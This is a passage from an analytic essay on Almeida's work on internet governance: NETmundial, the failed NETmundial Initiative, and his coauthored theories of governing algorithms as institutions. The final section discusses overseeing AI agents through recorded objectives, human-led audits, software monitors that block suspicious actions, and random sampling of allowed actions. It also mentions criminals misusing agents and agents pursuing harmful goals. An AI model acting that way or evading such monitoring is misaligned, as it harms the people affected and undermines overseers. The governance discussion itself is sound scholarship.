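NETmundial took place on April 23 and 24, 2014. Companies, civil society groups and technical experts participated on the same terms as ministers, whereas governments usually negotiate international agreements among themselves and let others watch.

The hall had four microphones, one each for governments, business, civil society, and the technical and academic community. After speaking, each group had to wait for the other three to take a turn before it could speak again. In separate rooms, participants amended the draft texts on a screen everyone could see. Others joined from about 30 sites around the world. SEPIN also reported at the time that the groups spoke in rotation and on an equal footing.

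Almeida's memory of the attendance is less reliable. He recalls 1,100 people from over 100 countries. A year after the event, SEPIN reported more than 900 participants from 90 countries, and another common figure is 1,480 from 97 countries. The totals may count different groups of people, but both of the other country counts are below 100.

He also speaks of two documents, while SEPIN describes one declaration in two parts. The first part sets out principles for internet governance, including human rights and an open, unified network. The second is a roadmap for reforming the institutions, with proposals to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum and make ICANN more international. The declaration was not binding.

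The participants approved it by acclamation. Almeida says India, Cuba and Russia were the only governments that did not approve it, but it also drew criticism from civil society.

In a closing statement, civil society groups said they were disappointed that the declaration did not endorse net neutrality and did not condemn mass surveillance strongly enough. The declaration says that participants disagreed about including the term "net neutrality" and that its principles already cover an open internet, and it recommends further discussion. It also warns that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust in the internet and calls for data collection to respect human rights law.

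The critics had a good case, since surveillance was the reason for the conference and Brazil had signed net neutrality into law at its opening. But the organizers wanted a text that all four groups could accept, and a stronger one would probably have lost the support of some governments and companies. Almeida had made the same trade-off at CGI.br, giving up speed and sometimes firmness for wider agreement.

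### The NETmundial Initiative

In November 2014, CGI.br, ICANN and the World Economic Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative, a platform where people could propose and fund projects on internet problems. It was meant to be a permanent follow-up to the conference, but it went badly. Almeida sat on its council.

The three founders had planned to give themselves permanent seats on the 25-member council. Critics compared this to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society and the Internet Architecture Board, two of the main technical bodies, refused to support the initiative. Many people also feared that it would compete with the Internet Governance Forum or give business and political elites too much influence. The founders gave up the permanent seats, but two places on the council stayed empty.

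SEPIN had presented the initiative as one of the main results of NETmundial. Its mandate ran out in July 2016, after ICANN and the World Economic Forum had decided to leave. It had produced little beyond an online map of internet problems and possible solutions. Its founders had decided on its structure before asking for support, whereas the conference had given each group an equal turn to speak.

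CGI.br had more success working within an existing institution, the UN's Internet Governance Forum. It hosted the forum in the northeastern state of Paraíba in November 2015, as Almeida was leaving SEPIN. More than 2,400 people from 116 countries attended, according to SEPIN.

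## How does Almeida think algorithms and AI should be governed?

Almeida developed all his main arguments about governing algorithms with co-authors. His first proposal came from his work on internet governance. He wrote it with Danilo Doneda, a data protection expert he had met in Brasília, and they published it in 2016, the year Almeida left CGI.br. He has since written on the subject with Urs Gasser, then executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, and with the political scientists Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras. Mendonça and Filgueiras probably contributed much of the political theory in the later arguments.

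### Governance by algorithms and of algorithms

Doneda and Almeida distinguish governance by algorithms, where algorithms make decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan or how much a ride costs, from governance of algorithms, where people set rules for algorithms and find out how they work. Other researchers already used these terms. In *Governance of algorithms*, Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2015) had examined the options for controlling algorithms that select information online.

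Almeida's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that several US courts use it to decide on parole, although neither the government nor the judges know its criteria, because its makers treat them as a trade secret. Without knowing how the program arrived at a score, a judge can't tell whether it is wrong, and a defendant can't argue against it.

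By 2022 there was some agreement that algorithms should be fair, transparent and explainable. Almeida thinks these standards are very hard to apply, because the code is complex and programs that learn from data keep changing. In 2016 he and Doneda wanted each country to have a commission that would set rules for algorithms in advance, with members from different sectors, as in CGI.br.

When Pesquisa FAPESP asked whether the idea had worked, Almeida said no, "because the problem remains". He cited the YouTube audit, in which his team could not see how the recommendations worked. A commission modeled closely on CGI.br would have had the same difficulty, because it could not have forced a company to reveal a trade secret.

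Outsiders can do more when they have the data. Almeida describes a study in which American researchers analyzed millions of hospital records and found that an algorithm assigned a lower treatment budget to black patients than to equally ill white patients. Once the researchers had shown the discrimination, it could be corrected.

### The layered model

In *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), Gasser and Almeida looked for a structure that could include many kinds of rules. They saw three obstacles to governing AI: few people understand the technology, societies disagree about what they want from it, and traditional lawmaking is poorly suited to something so uncertain and complex.

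Gasser and Almeida took their solution from computer networking, where engineers divide a complicated system into layers so they can work on one part without redesigning the rest. They placed three layers between AI applications and society.

| Layer | What it contains | When to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Algorithms and data, with standards for responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness | Near term |
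| Ethical | Principles for all AI applications, drawn from human rights and from bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE | Near term |
| Social and legal | Institutions, laws, certification and the allocation of responsibility | Medium to long term |

The timing follows from their advice to begin with standards and principles and to leave specific national laws until AI applications are mature. They also thought some layers would be necessary only where the risk was substantial and concrete.

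To illustrate the ethical layer, they imagined an AI system that analyzes an insurer's data and charges some people higher premiums because of their gender or age. They judged that this would violate the principle of equal or fair treatment. They did not apply the example to the other layers.

At the technical layer, the insurer would record which data the system used and let an auditor compare the premiums of men and women with otherwise similar records. The auditor would also check for indirect discrimination, because a system that isn't given a customer's gender may still infer it from their job or shopping. At the social and legal layer, a law would specify which variables insurers may use, a regulator would inspect the audits, and customers would have somewhere to complain.

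The example also exposes a weakness in the model. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents. Whether that is fair depends on whether fairness means equal prices or prices that follow risk. The auditor can measure the difference in premiums but needs an ethical decision to judge whether it is a fault. Gasser and Almeida list fairness among both the technical and the ethical principles, so the layers depend on each other more than layers in a computer network do. They did describe the layers as "interacting" and offered the model as an aid to thinking, not as a finished design.

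They gave present harms priority over the prospect of general AI. They defined "weak" AI as systems for narrow tasks, such as recognizing a voice or finding patterns in a medical scan. "Strong" AI would be self-aware and have genuine intelligence that it could apply to any problem. Experts disagreed about whether strong AI was possible, but weak AI was already causing problems that deserved attention.

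That was a sensible priority in 2017, but the distinction is much less useful now. Current models handle a very wide range of tasks, and they need rules whether or not they are self-aware. Almeida's later work gives more attention to the larger dangers. *Inteligência Artificial e democracia* (Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida, 2025) still deals mostly with present problems such as disinformation and bias, but it also mentions warnings that AI agents could pursue goals harmful to humanity, whoever set those goals.

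### Algorithms as institutions

In their 2023 book *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida moved from the question of which rules algorithms need to the claim that algorithms are themselves a kind of rule. They applied the idea to policing and security, government services, and recommendation systems. Their argument has five steps:

1. Institutions are lasting rules and practices that frame how people behave collectively.
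2. Algorithms do this too.
3. In a democracy, institutions with public consequences need authorization (a recognized process that gives them their power) and accountability (someone who must answer for how they use it).
4. Algorithms usually lack both.
5. Democratic societies should therefore democratize them.

The definition comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. In *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, a lecture named after the book, Almeida (2024) quoted their description of an institution as "a relatively enduring collection of rules and organized practices". Such rules outlast the people who follow them. Almeida gave dating apps as one example. On Tinder anyone could make the first move, while on Bumble only women could. Each company had written a rule of courtship into its software, and millions of people followed it.

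People also try to get around such rules, as they do with tax law. They learn what a recommendation system rewards and adjust their posts to get more attention or avoid removal. This supports the comparison with institutions, because people only try to get around rules that affect them.

Just and Latzer (2016), in *Governance by Algorithms*, had already treated software as an institution, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had long argued that "code is law". The book's main contribution was to combine several strands of institutional theory in one framework. The framework covers how people design an algorithm, its history, its rules, the power it gives, how users game it, and how people talk about it.

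#### Does the definition admit too much?

The computer scientist Fabio Kon, who reviewed the Brazilian edition favorably in Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), points out that "algorithm" also covers procedures for alphabetizing names or converting color pictures to black and white. Such procedures are not really institutions, so the second step holds only for some algorithms, and only together with the companies, agencies and users around them.

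Even with that restriction, the definition is broad. It covers a supermarket's ticket machine, which sets a lasting rule that frames how customers behave, though nobody wants to democratize it. Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida could reply that most institutions are harmless too, and that they are concerned with the ones that have serious public consequences. But then a regulator would decide what to control by looking at the consequences, and the word "institution" would add little. The legal scholar Paola Cantarini points out that the book has no systematic test for which algorithms are "high risk".

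Cantarini (2024), in *Algocracy, Algorithmic Institutionalism, Digital Rationality and Risks to Democracy*, also thinks the definition may exclude the systems it is meant to cover, because institutions have to be fairly stable, while machine learning systems and their outputs change as the systems learn. This objection is only partly convincing, since outputs can change while the rules stay the same. An electoral system produces different results each time, and a news feed can go on rewarding attention while the posts it shows change every minute. A stronger objection is that a company can rewrite its ranking rules overnight without telling anyone, whereas a government normally cannot change an electoral law that way.

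Cantarini also argues that institutions such as marriage influence people because people have learned their values, whereas many people don't know that an algorithm is making decisions about them. She would rather say that algorithms are becoming institutions. Her argument seems right for a hidden credit score, but less so for dating apps, whose users know the rules well. She also suggests that institutions are worth defending, but this doesn't weaken the book's argument, because March and Olsen's definition covers bad institutions as well as good ones.

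#### What kind of authorization is missing?

Cantarini's most useful question is what the three coauthors mean by a lack of authorization. Brazilian and European data protection laws already give companies several legal grounds for processing personal data, including consent. If they are objecting that this consent is often fictional, lawyers have been working on that problem for years.

One possible answer is that a user's consent to the use of her data does not give a platform authority to make rules for the public. By accepting the platform's terms, she lets it process her own data, but she cannot consent on her neighbors' behalf to how it ranks political news during an election.

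Another difficulty with that answer is that newspaper editors also decide which political news people see, without any vote, and democracies protect their independence. To show that a platform needs more authorization than a newspaper, Almeida and his coauthors have to rely on differences such as its size, its secrecy and the difficulty of leaving it. These are good reasons to hold platforms accountable, but weaker reasons to require public authorization.

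The argument is much stronger when governments use algorithms. A court or welfare office already exercises public power and has to justify its decisions. If it hands part of a decision to a program such as COMPAS, it should still have to justify that decision.

#### Who is the public of a global platform?

Filgueiras and colleagues want people to be able to judge the algorithmic institutions that affect them. The law determines who may vote in a national election, but a global platform affects billions of people, including some who don't use it. Those people have no common parliament or court.

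Almeida has proposed a hierarchy of institutions, with global ones at the top, national ones below them and algorithmic ones at the bottom. He also told Pesquisa FAPESP that rules should vary from place to place, because cultures differ and rich countries have more resources than poor ones. He said that Facebook concentrated most of its moderation features on five English-speaking countries and had much simpler systems elsewhere. National or regional rules could pressure companies to correct this.

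But national control does not protect everyone. In his lecture, Almeida cited Amnesty International's finding that Meta's business practices and algorithms contributed to violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Giving Myanmar's government or majority more control over Facebook would not necessarily have helped the Rohingya. Democratic governance of platforms therefore needs enforceable minority rights as well as participation.

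#### What would democratization involve?

Almeida's list of democratic values for algorithms includes participation, equality, pluralism, accountability, public debate and freedom. Cantarini objects that the book doesn't explain how anyone would monitor or enforce such values. She also says it leaves out social justice, human dignity and fundamental rights. Almeida did say in the 2024 lecture that social justice must be part of AI governance.

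In the lecture, Almeida also discussed a practical case, a medical algorithm that scores patients and so helps determine who lives and who dies. Programmers can decide how many decimal places the score has, but Almeida argued that the moral choice behind it should not belong to experts alone. The people governing the system used public participation, transparency, forecasts of each proposal's effects, and audits. Almeida said this changed the logic of the algorithm.

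The case shows that democratization can work when patients and doctors know what the algorithm is for and can see the likely results of each option. Democratization would be much harder with a commercial news feed, because its purposes are less clear and its owner can refuse to publish the rules.

Another reviewer, the legal scholar Fernandes (2024), calls the book excellent in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism* but thinks that democratizing algorithms also requires democratizing old national institutions and creating new global ones, which makes the task far larger. Cantarini makes a similar point more critically, asking whether democratization is enough when the coauthors accept that democracy was in crisis before AI.

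Filgueiras and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what democratizing AI means. They cite Johannes Himmelreich's paper "Against 'Democratizing AI'" as a rare dissent but don't answer his arguments. This omission is significant because courts, legislatures and regulators already have democratic authority, so anyone proposing new forms of participation has to show what those bodies cannot do.

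### Regulation and innovation

Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida call the choice between regulation and innovation a "fake dichotomy" in *AI Regulation Versus AI Innovation* (April 2025). They were addressing the claim, common among technology companies and in the new US administration, that regulation holds back AI.

They rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who distinguish inclusive from extractive institutions. Inclusive institutions give people broad opportunities, fair laws and a share in decisions, and they support long-term growth. Extractive institutions keep power and wealth with an elite. They may produce bursts of growth, but most people gain little.

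Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida argue that without good regulation, algorithmic institutions tend to become extractive, with a few companies profiting from everyone's data. They say extractive institutions weaken development in the long run, so democratic regulation protects innovation.

Almeida had seen some support for this view in 2015, when he accompanied President Rousseff to a meeting in the United States with technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google. He recalls that they wanted to know what the rules were, and that none of them asked about incentives to invest in Brazil. He also believes the Marco Civil helped companies by giving them a stable legal environment. However, companies that want clear rules may still oppose strict ones.

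The best counterargument starts from the same theory, in which inclusive economies need open markets where new companies can challenge old ones. Regulation can make this harder, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more sales than a startup can. Rules meant to restrain a few powerful companies may then protect them from competition. Almeida faced a version of this objection as secretary, in the dispute over the Certics certificate.

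A country can also lose by acting alone. If its rules delay a useful product, developers may launch it elsewhere, and local companies may fall behind. Filgueiras and colleagues mention this argument about competition between countries but don't test it against evidence from technology regulation. Acemoglu and Robinson studied the long-term development of whole societies, so their work cannot show whether a particular AI rule will help or harm innovation.

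Almeida and his coauthors are right that regulation and innovation can support each other, but that doesn't mean they always do, and a government still has to weigh the drawbacks of each rule.

Almeida takes a similarly balanced view of online content in Brazil. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that the law should hold platforms accountable, and described bill 2,630 of 2020, then stuck in Congress, as the measure that would set the limits. He also warned that the rules themselves need limits, so that companies afraid of fines do not drift into political censorship. The Senate passed Brazil's separate AI bill in December 2024, but Almeida's coauthored 2025 article on regulation and innovation does not discuss it.

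### AI agents

AI agents complicate the idea of algorithms as institutions, because agents also act. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that agents increasingly both set the rules and take part under them. For example, an agent that buys a company's supplies might decide what suppliers must submit, compare their offers and place the order itself.

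Almeida and his coauthors cite reports by the AI company Anthropic that criminals have used agents for cyberattacks and fraud. They also worry about mistakes, such as unauthorized payments, and about harm caused by several systems interacting, where it is hard to say who is responsible.

Many proposals for controlling agents rely on more automation, such as digital systems that identify, register and license them. The coauthors warn that if only algorithms can supervise algorithms, each new control leaves less room for human judgment. Gritsenko and Wood (2020) support part of this concern in *Algorithmic governance*, where they found that algorithms make governing more efficient but reduce the discretion of the people who govern.

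Almeida and colleagues want people to define and record each AI agent's objectives so that responsibility can be traced to a person. They also insist that audits remain "a human-led process". Recording objectives would help when a company gives an agent a careless instruction. It would help less with criminals, who have no reason to record their real aims, or with agents that pursue a reasonable goal in a harmful way nobody expected.

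The proposal also conflicts with its own starting point. The coauthors say machines make decisions much faster than people can oversee them, and they call for "continuous, technology-driven governance" in place of occasional checks. Later they warn against adding more layers of algorithmic controllers. But if people are too slow to supervise agents, human-led audits will come after the damage, and using software to supervise the agents instead will leave less room for human judgment, as the coauthors fear.

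They come close to a solution when they include automated systems among the tools of governance. Software could monitor agents continuously and block suspicious actions, while people set the limits, investigate serious cases and decide whether an agent may keep operating. Banks already divide the work of fighting fraud in a similar way. But the auditors would have to check a random sample of the actions the software allowed, as well as those it flagged. Otherwise they would see only what the software selected and would have little real control.

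Almeida and his coauthors favor polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies make decisions. They suggest local "sandboxes", where people try out AI systems under supervision and document the results. Their example is GovAI, an Australian government platform where public employees can experiment with AI tools. GovAI is a limited test of the idea, because a government has far more control over its own staff than over agents that private companies sell around the world.

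In their 2026 article, Almeida and his coauthors prefer direct participation in such local projects to "large multi-stakeholder councils". In 2017, Gasser and Almeida had suggested that a global multistakeholder committee could look after principles and emerging norms for AI. They described the committee as a "curator", with no stated power to enforce anything, and already named polycentric governance as a possible model. The 2026 article doesn't rule out councils, so the change is one of emphasis. Almeida had by then seen the council of the NETmundial Initiative achieve very little, but he and his coauthors don't give that as a reason for their preference.

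Local experiments cannot do all of the committee's work. Almeida and colleagues describe current AI governance as polycentric, and as weak because it has no defined center. Adding more centers would not fix this unless they had a way to work together. If a company in one country runs an agent that causes damage in another, someone has to decide whose rules apply and who must pay. A sandbox can reveal the problem before it spreads, but settling it requires an agreement between the countries or a body that both accept.
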